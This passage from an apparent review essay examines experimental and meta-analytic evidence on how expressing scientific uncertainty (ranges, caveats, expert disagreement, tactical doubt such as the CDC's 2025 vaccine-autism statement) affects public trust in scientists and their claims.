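Half of the respondents then read a passage in which scientists predicted that warming would make storms such as hurricanes more intense, and that the sea would surge as high as 20 feet along hundreds of miles of coastline and flood cities. The surges could make the damage from higher seas "worse in unpredictable ways".

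| Prediction | Trust in scientists without the storm passage | Trust in scientists with the storm passage |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 feet | Baseline | No change from the passage |
| About 4 feet, at worst 7 | Lower than with the full range | No change from the passage |
| About 4 feet, at best 1 and at worst 7 | 7.9 points above the baseline | 4.9 points below the baseline |

The points are percentage points in the share of respondents who reported high trust in scientists, as given in Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Giesbrecht's *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* reports the null results for the storm passage. Respondents who trusted the scientists more also accepted the prediction more readily, and those who read the full range saw sea-level rise as a more serious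 problem. The pattern held across education levels and political parties.

If the researchers divided respondents evenly, about 196 people read each message, and sampling error alone could easily produce a 5-point gap between two groups of that size. The 4.9-point fall below the baseline is therefore weak evidence on its own. The nearly 13-point gap between people who read the full range with and without the storm passage is much harder to attribute to chance.

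Uncertainty is bounded when the speaker gives a lower and an upper limit, such as 1 foot and 7 feet, and expects the outcome to fall between them. It is unbounded when the speaker says that no one can set limits on some important part of the outcome, as with the damage from storm surges. Giesbrecht calls the storm passage a statement of "irreducible" uncertainty, but that word would also fit a roulette wheel, where the next number is unpredictable even though all the possible numbers are known. A vague caveat such as "it could be higher or lower" doesn't express unbounded uncertainty, because the speaker may have limits in mind without stating them.

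The extreme case of uncertainty is a possibility that no one has thought of. Van der Bles and colleagues compare it to a criminal who is not on the list of suspects and point out that it is hard to put a probability on "none of the above".

Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that limits might help because a speaker who names a range appears to have some control over the uncertainty, even to listeners who have never heard of a confidence interval. Admitting that no one can set limits would remove that impression. Kerr and colleagues suggest that one reason vague caveats lower trust is ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones.

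Both explanations fit the loss of trust after the full range, but not the other results. If admitting unbounded uncertainty reduced trust in scientists by itself, the storm passage should also have reduced it after the plain prediction. Readers who had just learned that the worst case was 7 feet may have felt misled when they read about surges of 20 feet, but people who read the worst case without the best case had the same reason to feel misled, and the passage did not change their trust.

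Howe and colleagues suppose that the storm passage drew attention to the worst case. This would matter most to people who were reassured by the possibility of a 1-foot rise, which only those who read the full range knew about. That could explain the pattern, but it is a guess made after seeing the results.

The storm passage also contained much more than an admission that knowledge is limited. It was alarming, included a large number, and described damage, while the range described sea level. A cleaner test would add one sentence about sea level, for instance that the rise could exceed 7 feet if the ice sheets collapse and that nobody can tell by how much. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that unbounded uncertainty does harm comes from one passage about hurricanes in one survey.

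### Forecasts that listeners can check

Weather forecasters usually work with bounded uncertainty. A 30% chance of frost implies a 70% chance of no frost, so every possible outcome has a probability. Stedtnitz and colleagues report that in Joslyn and LeClerc's 2012 experiments, people who received uncertainty information took precautions more often when the weather called for them and less often when it didn't. Joslyn and LeClerc's work also suggests that numerical estimates of uncertainty raise trust in weather forecasts and reduce the effect of forecast errors.

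One possible reason, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggest in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, is that a forecast may seem more correct if the weather falls within its predicted range. For example, if the temperature drops to −1 °C, a forecast low of exactly 0 °C is wrong, but a forecast low between −2 and 2 °C is right.

This can happen only because listeners see how the forecasts turn out. By morning they know whether there was a frost, and over several winters they could learn whether frost follows about three in ten of the 30% forecasts. Most adults who read a prediction for the next 100 years won't live to see how it turns out. Even if they did, they could learn little about the forecaster's calibration from one outcome.

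Howe and colleagues' respondents trusted a 100-year forecast more when it came with a range, so people don't need quick feedback on a forecast for a range to raise their trust. Kerr and colleagues also list a study of climate projections by Joslyn and LeClerc among those in which expressing uncertainty raised trust. But people may judge climate forecasts using habits they learned from weather forecasts, hundreds of which they have seen miss by a few degrees. They have no comparable experience of forecasts about events that have never happened.

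### No credible worst case

Some forecasters can't honestly offer a range, perhaps because they lack past cases or a tested model. People who warn about unprecedented events, such as an AI catastrophe, are often in this position. The sea-level survey is less discouraging for them than the general warning that too much uncertainty backfires. Trust fell when scientists gave upper and lower limits and then described unpredictable storms that those limits didn't cover. When scientists gave a single estimate and then described the storms, they kept as much trust as those who gave only the estimate.

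The nearest equivalent for a projection is the vague caveat in Kerr and colleagues' experiment, which lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. Together, the two results suggest that if forecasters admit they can't put limits on the uncertainty, people will trust the claim somewhat less, which may be appropriate, but will trust the forecasters about as much as before. The forecasters give up the extra trust that a range might have earned, though only Howe and colleagues' experiment showed such a gain.

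When forecasters can calculate limits for only part of a problem, the most informative option is to give those limits and explain what lies outside them, but that combination did worst in the sea-level survey. Howe told Stanford News that scientists could highlight uncertainty with predictable bounds without overwhelming the public with factors that no one can quantify. For sea level, that would mean keeping the public's trust partly by leaving out storm surges, a known danger that may matter more to someone living on the coast than whether the sea rises 3 feet or 5.

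Inventing a range would be worse. Listeners can rarely tell an invented upper limit from a calculated one, so they would probably trust both equally at first. If the outcome later fell outside the range, the forecaster would have been wrong about the limits as well as the estimate. Kerr and colleagues leave to future research whether having given a range would still protect a speaker's credibility in that case.

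## Who raises the doubt: the scientist, a rival expert or an interested party

In most experiments so far, the same source gave both the number and the doubt about it, and readers knew little about that source. In public arguments, the doubt often comes from someone else, such as a rival researcher, a campaigner or a minister, and listeners may have their own ideas about that person's motives.

### Scientists who doubt their own work

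News reports on research usually leave out its limitations. Jensen tested whether including them changes what readers think of the people involved in the doctoral dissertation *Simplifying Science* (2007; published as an article in 2008). Each of 910 undergraduates read one of five news stories about cancer research, for example on whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, prevents prostate cancer. The stories contained no caveats, a few or many. The caveats came either from the scientists who did the study or from scientists not involved in it.

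Jensen's readers found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the stories contained more caveats and the study's own scientists voiced them. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reports that ratings of expertise did not change. The readers therefore credited the scientists with honesty without marking them down for competence, unlike some of Johnson and Slovic's readers.

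Later results were weaker. When Ratcliff, Jensen and others repeated the experiment in 2018 with people in shopping malls, the scientists' own caveats made the journalists seem more credible, but not the scientists.

Another follow-up, by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues (2011), seems to point the other way. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research* tested four stories on 1,082 people. Caveats made readers slightly less fatalistic about cancer. Trust in the medical professions rose when the story mentioned a second researcher who had not worked on the study. Van der Bles and colleagues describe this as a gain from doubts that outsiders raised.

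The two results may both be right, because readers in the first experiment rated the scientists in the story and readers in 2011 rated the medical professions as a whole. An outsider who questions a study could make its authors look careless while also suggesting that medical research is closely checked. Hendriks and Jucks (2020), in *Does Scientific Uncertainty in News Articles Affect Readers’ Trust and Decision-Making?*, think the 2011 gain may have come from having more experts in the article rather than from the doubt.

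Ratcliff and Wicke (2022), in *How the public evaluates media representations of uncertain science*, varied the doubt and its source separately. Americans read a news article about newly discovered genetic markers for depression. The article presented the discovery as either certain or uncertain, with comments from either the scientists who made it or outsiders. A typical doubtful comment was that more research was needed to learn whether the markers would improve treatment.

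Presenting the discovery as uncertain had no overall effect on the article's credibility, trust in the scientists or willingness to take part in genomic research. But readers found the article more credible and the scientists more objective when the scientists themselves voiced the doubt. Credibility was lowest when outsiders voiced it, according to Torres Vera's summary in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*. Readers who wanted information about uncertainty also trusted the scientists more when the article included it, especially when it came from the scientists.

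The finding that caveats raise trust in scientists has not held up well outside a student sample. A more robust finding is that scientists do better to voice their own doubts than to leave that to outsiders, at least when readers judge the study they are reading about.

### Why the speaker's motive matters

Attribution theory, the study of how people infer the causes of behaviour, offers an explanation. When a scientist expresses doubt, listeners may attribute it to the subject (a hard question), the method (a small study) or the scientist (incompetence or self-interest). Doubt attributed to the subject or method gives them little reason to think less of the scientist.

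If the engineer at the port admits that the 40 cm estimate depends on only 30 years of tide records, residents can't easily put the admission down to self-interest, because it weakens the engineer's own work. Residents have an obvious reason to suspect self-interest if the same remark comes from a rival firm that wants the contract. Marketing researchers reason in the same way about advertisements that mention a product's drawback. Customers find such advertisements more credible but may be less inclined to buy, so trust in the source can differ from trust in the claim.

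Steijaert, Schaap and van 't Riet (2021) tested this account on 88 students and recent graduates in the Netherlands. Gretton and Mastroianni count the experiment as evidence that caveats can raise trust. Each person read two medical news stories. In one, the lead researcher named two limitations of the study and urged caution. In the other, the lead researcher made two favourable remarks and called the study a breakthrough.

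On a scale from 0 to 100, readers' trust averaged 76 for the cautious researcher and 55 for the enthusiastic one. Readers also rated the cautious researcher as less biased (26 against 52), and this difference statistically accounted for about three quarters of the gap in trust. When asked how much of €10 they would give to each project, readers allotted about €1.30 more to the cautious researcher.

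The gap in trust is very large for this field, and the design probably inflated it. No story had a neutral version, so the gap may reflect distrust of the breakthrough claim as much as trust in the caveats. Each person also read both kinds of story and could compare them. Based only on the first story they read, people would have given the cautious researcher about €3.95 and the enthusiastic one about €3.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. The trust questions also included one on whether the researcher was biased, which guarantees some link between perceived bias and trust.

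Scientists who express doubts about their own work can also lose trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which a scientist called an estimate of how common long COVID is "of limited significance". Readers trusted this scientist less than one who gave no caveat, although their ratings of the two scientists' integrity, benevolence and competence did not differ. Gretton and Mastroianni suspect the caveat was too strong. Readers may have wondered why anyone would announce a result and then dismiss it.

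In one experiment, colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave people a worse impression of the speaker, while professional ones such as "may" did not. The difference appeared only among people with weaker scientific reasoning. Perhaps "may" sounds like normal scientific caution, while "sort of" makes the speaker sound unsure.

### Experts who contradict each other

If one expert predicts that a medicine will help 30% of patients and another predicts 70%, at least one of them is wrong. Listeners usually can't tell which, so they may decide that neither is reliable. Two experts who both say that nobody knows the answer can both be right. In an older study that van der Bles and colleagues cite, people who heard that experts were split over whether aluminium is linked to Alzheimer's disease found the experts less credible than did people who heard that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain.

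Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, compared the two situations using numerical estimates. In their first experiment, 100 British and American adults imagined four decisions, such as whether to buy a new medicine for a respiratory disease. Two bloggers estimated how many patients would improve. For half the participants, both bloggers gave a range of 30% to 70%. For the other half, one said 30% and the other 70%. The estimates spanned the same range in both cases, so only the bloggers' agreement differed.

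Participants gave the two bloggers a single credibility rating from 0 to 100. Across the four decisions, the average was 41 when the bloggers agreed and 24 when they contradicted each other. For the medicine, the averages were 39 and 21.

The researchers also measured how much the contradiction put people off the uncertain option. They repeatedly offered each person a choice between that option and one with an exact chance of success, and adjusted the exact chance until the person had no preference. The middle of the estimates was 50% whether or not the bloggers agreed. On average, people valued the uncertain option as highly as an exact chance of 45% when the bloggers agreed and 38% when they didn't.

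A second experiment, with 195 people, used only the medicine and changed the occupation of the two sources. This time, each participant saw both the agreeing and the contradicting pair.

| Occupation of the two sources | Credibility when both say 30% to 70% | Credibility when one says 30% and the other 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 49 | 38 |
| Doctors | 62 | 51 |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 |

Contradicting each other reduced the doctors' credibility about as much as it did that of sources with no stated occupation. The politicians lost somewhat more, but chance could explain the difference. Doctors who contradicted each other were still about as credible as sources with no stated occupation who agreed, because doctors were more credible to begin with. However, 36% of participants rated the contradicting pair at least as highly as the agreeing pair, and these people tended to be more trusting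 in general.

In the third experiment, 240 people first saw two sources who agreed, with no occupation given, and then two who contradicted each other. Half learned that the contradicting sources were both doctors only after rating them. This group's credibility ratings of the sources fell from 54 to 39 with the disagreement and returned to 55 once they learned the occupation. Among people who learned the occupation at once, the ratings fell less, from 54 to 49, but did not recover fully.

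Zhu and colleagues suggest that people have trouble taking in a contradiction and an occupation at the same time, which would make information given later more effective. People who answer the same question twice, with one new fact in between, may also assume that the fact should change their answer. The label "doctors" compensated for the damage done by contradiction but did not remove it. Contradicting doctors scored as high as agreeing strangers, but agreeing doctors scored higher in the second experiment.

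Because participants gave one rating for both sources, the results don't show whether they distrusted both or believed one over the other. They had no reason to favour either, since the bloggers were strangers and the medicine was imaginary. But when AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, listeners may already favour one side.

Evidence from real topics is mixed. In Sweden, epidemiologists and toxicologists argued in public about whether acrylamide, a chemical that forms in fried and baked food, causes cancer. Van der Bles and colleagues cite Löfstedt, who attributed a loss of public trust in scientists to the dispute. They also describe a study by Jensen and Hurley in which uncertainty about the health effects of dioxin, a possible carcinogen, made scientists more credible, while conflicting stories about bringing wolves back to parts of the United States made them less credible.

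Gretton and Mastroianni report that conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists, and that conflict between researchers or findings reduced it more than one source changing its advice. This fits the pooled evidence, in which disagreement tends to have worse effects than other kinds of uncertainty. When a source changes its advice, listeners can assume it has learned something new rather than conclude that anyone was incompetent.

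Gretton and Mastroianni cite work by Aklin and Urpelainen, who found that greater agreement among experts raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists. It lowered support among people who didn't, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion.

### Doubt as a tactic

Someone who wants to delay a policy or protect a product can exploit these reactions by making a settled question look open. Hendriks and Jucks cite studies of climate-sceptic blogs where writers and commenters attack data and methods to suggest that climate scientists still disagree about climate change. Such doubt can be hard to tell from an honest caveat, because each statement may be true on its own.

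On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its online statement about vaccines and autism. It had previously told the public that there was no link, as a large body of research shows. In the new text, quoted in Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), the agency calls that claim not evidence-based because studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The CDC made the change at the behest of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*.

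No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so "not ruled out" applies to settled questions as well as open ones. Like other vague caveats, the phrase doesn't indicate how large an effect the studies still allow.

Robert Böhm and colleagues measured the effect in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, 30 April 2026). They assigned 2,989 US adults to read the old statement, the new one or, as a control, neither. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about vaccines, science and government on a 7-point scale.

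People who read the CDC's new statement thought side effects more likely, worried more about vaccine safety, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the agency less. *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, a press release from the Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine, one of the researchers' employers, adds that these readers were more likely to endorse thinking typical of science denial. This included citing studies selectively, demanding unrealistic levels of evidence and reasoning like a conspiracy theorist. The effects were similar whatever people's politics. The old statement tended to make people less uncertain and more willing to get vaccinated.

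The experiment is good evidence that an official statement can shift opinion immediately, but it doesn't isolate uncertainty as the cause. The new text also said that "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities", an accusation of misconduct that could by itself lower trust in the CDC and encourage conspiracy thinking. To separate the effects of the accusation and the uncertainty, the experiment would need another group that read only that a link had not been ruled out. The researchers also measured vaccination intentions just after reading, not actual vaccinations.

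The CDC lost trust when it doubted its own earlier claim, although the attribution account might predict that it would seem more honest, as Jensen's scientists did. The accusation may be the reason, since it implies that health officials, perhaps including the CDC's own, had misled people. Readers may instead have seen the doubt as serving Kennedy's cause, but this is less likely because the effect did not depend on party, and Republicans would presumably suspect Kennedy less than Democrats would.

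Opinion outside the experiment followed party lines more closely. PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026) reported a 2026 poll in which Republican voters were the only group whose trust had risen since April 2025, from 63% to 67%. The poll is compatible with the experiment because it reflects everything that happened at the agency that year, including the change of leadership, rather than the effect of one statement. It suggests that even when a message has the same immediate effect on everyone, trust can move in opposite directions depending on how people regard the officials in charge.

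Exaggerated doubt doesn't always reduce trust. Hendriks and Jucks had participants read a text that overstated how uncertain scientific methods are, as a climate sceptic might, before a news article on climate research. These participants trusted the scientists no less than other participants did after reading that uncertainty is to be expected. The exaggerated text was about science in general, whereas the CDC's was about a specific danger to children and came from an official body.

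### Telling honest doubt from tactical doubt

The attribution account suggests that listeners should ask whether the doubt serves the speaker's interests. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* tested this by having one person dispute a scientist's claim. Readers trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (d = 0.15). The critic's expertise had a larger effect, and readers trusted the scientist more when the critic was an expert in an unrelated field than when the critic knew the subject (d = 0.39). Only readers with greater scientific literacy took either fact into account.

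Motive is also an easy cue to abuse. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* found that alleging a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to a scientist's claim, while calling the scientist sloppy or poorly educated did not. Someone who wants to discredit an honest scientist may therefore only need to suggest a hidden motive. The CDC's sentence about ignored studies suggests such a motive for health authorities in general. A doubt raised by someone with a motive can still be correct, since a company that criticises a rival's study may have found a real error.

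Teaching people how research works may not help much either. In their first study, with 207 students, Hendriks and Jucks had some participants read about experimental methods and mathematical models before an article that described uncertainty about how climate change affects ocean life. They expected this to increase trust in climate scientists, but these participants trusted the scientists' assertions less than those who read the article without the explanation.

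The content of a doubt may be a better guide than who raises it. Böhm argues that anyone who communicates uncertainty should place it within the overall state of research. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports that the team wants uncertainty communicated in proportion to the evidence and does not oppose openness about it. Most listeners can't judge that proportion, but they can sometimes notice what a speaker leaves out. A speaker giving an honest caveat usually says what evidence is missing, such as tide records from before a certain year, and roughly how much it matters.

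Listeners can also check whether a speaker applies the same standard to both sides. In its new text, the CDC treats the many studies that found no link as inconclusive because they can't exclude every possibility, but it doesn't hold the studies supporting a link, which it says authorities ignored, to a comparable standard. No experiment has shown that ordinary readers notice such a double standard, or that pointing it out would protect their trust in honest caveats.

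## The average effect across studies, and the audiences that differ from it

The experiments described so far had mixed results. A range of projected deaths did not detectably reduce trust in Britain but lowered trust in scientists in the United States. A scientist's own caveats raised students' trust but not shoppers'. Three teams have combined studies like these to estimate the average effect of uncertainty, and they reached different conclusions, largely because they measured different things.

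### Three syntheses

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 articles and book chapters, which reported 68 experiments on 38,947 people. In each experiment, people read a single message about science, with or without some expression of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice noted which outcomes rose or fell significantly in each publication and looked for patterns across their four types of uncertainty, but they did not calculate an average effect. Most of the harm came from messages that reported disagreement among experts or findings. Ranges and probabilities either helped or made no difference.

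A meta-analysis converts each result into a common unit, usually d, and averages the results, giving more weight to more precise studies. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) did this for 71 studies with 62,895 participants. It used three types of uncertainty because it merged knowledge gaps with the general possibility that later research may overturn a finding. The table gives its averages, with the number of results behind each in brackets. "ns" means not statistically significant.

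| Type of uncertainty | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gaps | 0.29 (9) | 0.09 (13) | −0.05 ns (6) | −0.07 ns (6) |
| Disagreement | 0.41 (17) | −0.08 ns (12) | −0.12 (10) | −0.12 ns (11) |
| Technical | 0.13 (15) | −0.06 ns (23) | −0.15 (3) | 0.04 ns (3) |

Admitting a knowledge gap raised credibility slightly (d = 0.09). The average person who read the admission found the message or its source more credible than about 54% of the control group did.

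Dries and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of trust in the source included 28 studies that compared a message containing uncertainty with one that didn't. The average effect was no different from zero, and 23 of the 28 studies found no significant effect.

### Where the syntheses conflict

The sharpest conflict is over expert disagreement, which accounts for most of the harm in Gustafson and Rice's review but has no significant effect on credibility in Guo and colleagues' averages. Much of the conflict arises because Gustafson and Rice also count as harm a fall in how certain readers think the experts are or how certain readers feel themselves. Seven of the 17 publications they list as showing harm from disagreement record only a fall of this kind. But readers who think experts are less certain after learning that they disagree have understood the text. Four of the 17 publications record a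 significant loss of credibility.

Guo and colleagues treat perceived uncertainty as a separate outcome, and disagreement affects it more than the other two types of uncertainty do. Without that outcome, the two syntheses look much more alike. Disagreement reliably makes a claim seem less settled and sometimes makes people less inclined to believe it, but it does not reliably make them think less of the message or the people behind it.

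Zhu and colleagues found a large loss of credibility when two sources contradicted each other (d of about 0.5), compared with the average of −0.08. The difference may be because the contradiction was almost all that their participants knew about the sources. In a typical study in Guo and colleagues' set, people read a text of about 120 words in which the disagreement was only one element.

The conflict over ranges is partly due to inconsistent labelling. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a vague sentence, saying a figure "could be somewhat higher or lower", clearly lowered trust in the number. Gustafson and Rice classify that sentence as a knowledge gap, while Guo and colleagues give nearly the same sentence as an example of technical uncertainty. This helps explain why knowledge gaps had mixed results in the 2020 review (six publications with gains and seven with losses) but slightly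 favourable ones in the 2025 review, and why technical uncertainty appears harmless in 2020 and very slightly harmful in 2025.

Gustafson and Rice's statement that technical uncertainty never did harm is also a little too strong. Their table shows that Johnson and Slovic's range raised trust in the agency but lowered ratings of its expertise. Not all of the seven publications with gains are about trust. In one, people who read a range for their cancer risk worried more about cancer, and in another they saw the risk as lower, which was the purpose of the message.

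Counting significant results also hides small effects. If a caveat lowers trust by d = 0.1, a study comparing 190 people who read it with 190 who didn't, about the median size in Guo and colleagues' set, would find a significant drop only about one time in six. A reviewer who counts significant results would conclude that the caveat is harmless, but averaging enough of these studies would reveal the effect.

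Guo and colleagues kept 43 articles in their synthesis and dropped 23 others because they could not get the necessary statistics, either from the articles or from their authors. Researchers may report null results in less detail, in which case the true averages would be even closer to zero. Guo and colleagues found no sign of publication bias among the studies they kept.

Guo and colleagues also combined the credibility of the message with the credibility of its source. Van der Bles and colleagues' vague sentence lowered trust in the number more than twice as much as trust in the people who produced it, so an average that mixes the two will understate the effect on the claim and may overstate the effect on the speaker. The 2026 meta-analysis avoids this problem by leaving out trust in the claim, so its null result doesn't show that listeners will still believe a figure after hearing how uncertain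 it is.

### Hedged controls and fictitious speakers

Dries and colleagues also criticise the design of these studies. *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), an article in Reporterzy.info, an online magazine for journalists, gives the counts. In 18 of the 28 studies, the control text already contained words such as "about" or "maybe". In nine, the researchers changed something besides the uncertainty, for instance by making the text more complex or adding unrelated information. Only seven studies had neither fault.

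A hedge in the control text should shrink the difference between the groups, because both then read something uncertain. The size of this effect depends on whether readers notice the hedge. Van der Bles and colleagues found that "estimated" and "around" did not make a number seem less certain, so a control text with "about" in it is probably close to one without. "Maybe" is harder to overlook. The average across the seven studies with unhedged controls was also indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that hedged controls did not cause the null result. But an average of seven studies is less precise than an average of 28, so a small loss or gain in trust could easily go undetected.

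Other control texts have the opposite fault of asserting certainty instead of just leaving doubt out. The engineer at the port could say "the sea will rise 40 cm" or "we know for certain that the sea will rise 40 cm". Comparing a caveat with the plain sentence tests whether mentioning doubt helps. Comparing it with the emphatic sentence also tests whether people dislike exaggeration, and the caveat may do better only because the emphatic sentence sounds boastful. A synthesis that mixes the two comparisons averages two different effects.

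Researchers invented the situation in 27 of the 28 studies, and 15 studies named no author. People who aren't told the source of a figure have no opinion of that source to revise, and they may simply rate how trustworthy similar texts usually seem. A real health agency's regular audience has years of experience with it. They might barely react to one caveat, or might react strongly because the agency had always sounded sure before. Almost all the researchers, like van der Bles and colleagues, measured trust immediately after people had read the text.

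### What an average of zero leaves open

The syntheses show that the common fear of ruining one's reputation by admitting doubt is exaggerated. Guo and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for the average effect on credibility both include zero, running from −0.19 to 0.02 for disagreement and from −0.13 to 0.02 for technical uncertainty. Average losses much larger than a fifth of a standard deviation are therefore unlikely.

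These intervals describe the average effect, which can differ from the effect on a particular audience. Suppose the engineer adds a caveat to the 40 cm forecast, and trust rises by d = 0.3 in half of the residents and falls by d = 0.3 in the other half. The average change is zero, so a council that sees only the average would wrongly conclude that the caveat affected nobody's trust.

The average also depends on the mix of residents in the town. If 80% belong to the group that loses trust, the caveat lowers average trust by 0.18. If only 20% do, the caveat raises average trust by 0.18. Two researchers could test the same caveat in two such towns and correctly report opposite effects, and a meta-analysis of their studies would find an average effect of zero.

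Ratings collected after the caveat would not reveal the split on their own. If both halves began with the same level of trust, the caveat would widen the spread of answers by only about 4%, and if the half that lost trust began with more of it, the caveat could even narrow the spread. Researchers would need to know beforehand what divides the two halves and measure it. In a study of 380 people, they would then detect this split about four times in five. If the caveat moved each half by only 0.1, they would detect it about one time in six, so a study may find no difference between two kinds of reader because it is too small.

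Five of the 28 studies in the 2026 synthesis found that uncertainty significantly affected trust in the source. If it had no effect, about one or two studies would be expected to find one by chance. Journals' preference for significant results could explain the excess, but so could real effects in particular groups.

### Whether the evidence fits what people already believe

Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found a split much like the one in the port. They expected a caveat to reduce trust in a speaker among people whose beliefs the evidence supports and increase it among people whose beliefs the evidence contradicts. They reasoned that doubt weakens the evidence, which makes it less welcome to believers and less challenging to sceptics.

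In September 2023, 601 Americans said how safe they thought the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were. They then answered questions about themselves and did a spot-the-difference puzzle meant to take their minds off their earlier answers. Next, they read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute reporting either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. For some participants, the statement added that the finding was uncertain because data were missing.

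The researchers scored how well the statement fitted each person's belief. Someone who believed the vaccines were safe could score high after reading "no link", and so could someone who believed they were unsafe after reading "link".

In January 2024, the researchers repeated the experiment on a different topic with 1,001 Americans. They asked participants whether extreme weather had become more frequent in the United States since 1900, then told them that hurricanes either had or had not become more frequent over that period.

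The table shows roughly how much the caveat changed trust, in standard deviations. The figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Dries and colleagues report. A poor fit means one standard deviation below average, and a good fit means one above.

| Topic and outcome | Evidence fits poorly | Average fit | Evidence fits well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, trust in the information | +0.31 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
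| Vaccines, trust in the institute | +0.34 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| Hurricanes, trust in the information | +0.42 | +0.02 | −0.38 |
| Hurricanes, trust in the institute | +0.53 | +0.12 | −0.29 |

The middle column shows one small gain, in trust in the institute that reported on hurricanes, and three effects that chance could explain. The changes in the outer columns go in opposite directions, and they are as large as most of those from the vague caveats in earlier experiments.

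The caveat made people's trust depend less on whether they agreed with the institute. Without it, people gave much higher ratings to an institute that told them what they already believed. In the hurricane experiment, believers and doubters rated the institute about equally when it admitted uncertainty.

The hurricane experiment also shows that the reaction isn't limited to one political camp. People who thought extreme weather had become more frequent trusted a report of "no increase" more when it included caveats, and a report of "an increase" less. People who thought it had not become more frequent showed the opposite pattern, and more strongly. In the vaccine experiment, the split appeared only among people who read that there was no link. Dries and colleagues note that, by chance, fewer people with extreme views had read the other version, and that the study was too small to analyse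 each version separately.

Participants in the hurricane group also rated how consistent the statement seemed with their own view. The caveat made unwelcome evidence seem closer to people's views and welcome evidence seem further away, as the theory predicts. The result doesn't show whether people reach these judgments by reasoning or simply feel less threatened.

Earlier studies in Gustafson and Rice's table show signs of the same pattern. In one experiment on climate change, giving a range raised credibility only among people who doubted the warming. In another, it had a more positive effect on Republicans than on Democrats. In a 1998 study, statements about scientists' uncertainty made people more accepting of genetically modified organisms, particularly people who had opposed them.

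Van der Bles and colleagues, by contrast, found that caveats had similar effects on people with different prior attitudes, even on immigration. Dries and colleagues suspect those texts were not controversial enough, since attitudes made little difference to how much people trusted the figures in the first place. The kind of doubt may also matter. Saying that a migration figure "could be higher or lower" helps neither side of the argument, but saying that a report of "no link" is uncertain makes a link seem more likely, which helps one side. If this is right, a caveat about a number's precision should divide an audience less than a caveat about whether something is true. No one has compared the two directly.

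Dries and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people at each level of belief. This makes a split by belief easier to detect, but the sample does not represent the public. On a subject where most people already accept the evidence, their results would imply an average loss of trust. They used an unnamed institute because Americans' trust in real ones, such as the National Institutes of Health, depends on political party, and they warn that people might react differently to a known speaker. They also tested only verbal caveats, which tend to have larger effects than numerical ranges.

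### Countries, literacy and tolerance of doubt

Guo and colleagues also compared countries using the psychologist Geert Hofstede's index of how threatened the members of a culture feel by unknown situations. Uncertainty lowered credibility in countries that score high, such as Japan and South Korea (d = −0.15), but made almost no difference in countries that score low, such as the United States (d = 0.01).

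However, most of the samples from high-scoring countries came from Kerr and colleagues' 12-country survey, which used a single text about COVID-19. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered credibility for health topics (d = −0.08) but not for technology or the environment. The apparent effect of culture may therefore partly reflect the subject or that particular text. In Kerr and colleagues' survey, only people in South Korea reacted somewhat differently. People in Japan and France trusted the source less than others did, with or without a caveat. The vague sentence's effect on trust in the source was so small that the researchers could detect it only by combining all 12 countries.

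A country's score also can't show how much uncertainty a particular person tolerates, which two other teams have measured. In *Too sure or not sure enough*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) gave Americans excerpts of journalism about brain imaging that presented the field either as full of uncertainty or as certain enough to be close to reading minds. The results suggest that, among people who know a lot about science, trust may depend on whether the writer's uncertainty matches how much uncertainty the reader tolerates. Readers who are comfortable with doubt may find a confident writer naive, while those who dislike it may find a cautious writer evasive.

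This idea is promising but not yet established. Strydhorst and Landrum found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, and researchers who examine many combinations of traits will find some patterns by chance. The excerpts that predicted mind-reading also expressed an extreme form of confidence. *Navigating doubt* (2026) reports that neither health literacy nor intolerance of uncertainty changed people's reactions to uncertainty about a medical treatment.

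Other findings on literacy don't agree either. In a study of conflicting information about mammograms, cited by Dries and colleagues, scientists lost credibility only among people who understood research poorly. In a survey experiment on vaccines, included in Gustafson and Rice's review, people with higher literacy reacted more negatively to uncertainty. This may be partly because "literacy" sometimes means knowing facts and sometimes means understanding how research works. In another experiment in the same review, people who see science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate change than those who see it as a search for absolute truths. Such beliefs about science might predict reactions better than quiz scores do.

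### Beliefs, intentions and sharing

Caveats can affect more than trust. Guo and colleagues found that reporting disagreement or technical uncertainty slightly worsened people's attitudes and beliefs, which they combined, by 0.12 and 0.15, whereas reporting knowledge gaps did not. Part of that decline may be people correctly believing a claim less once they know its limits. The figure for technical uncertainty comes from only three results.

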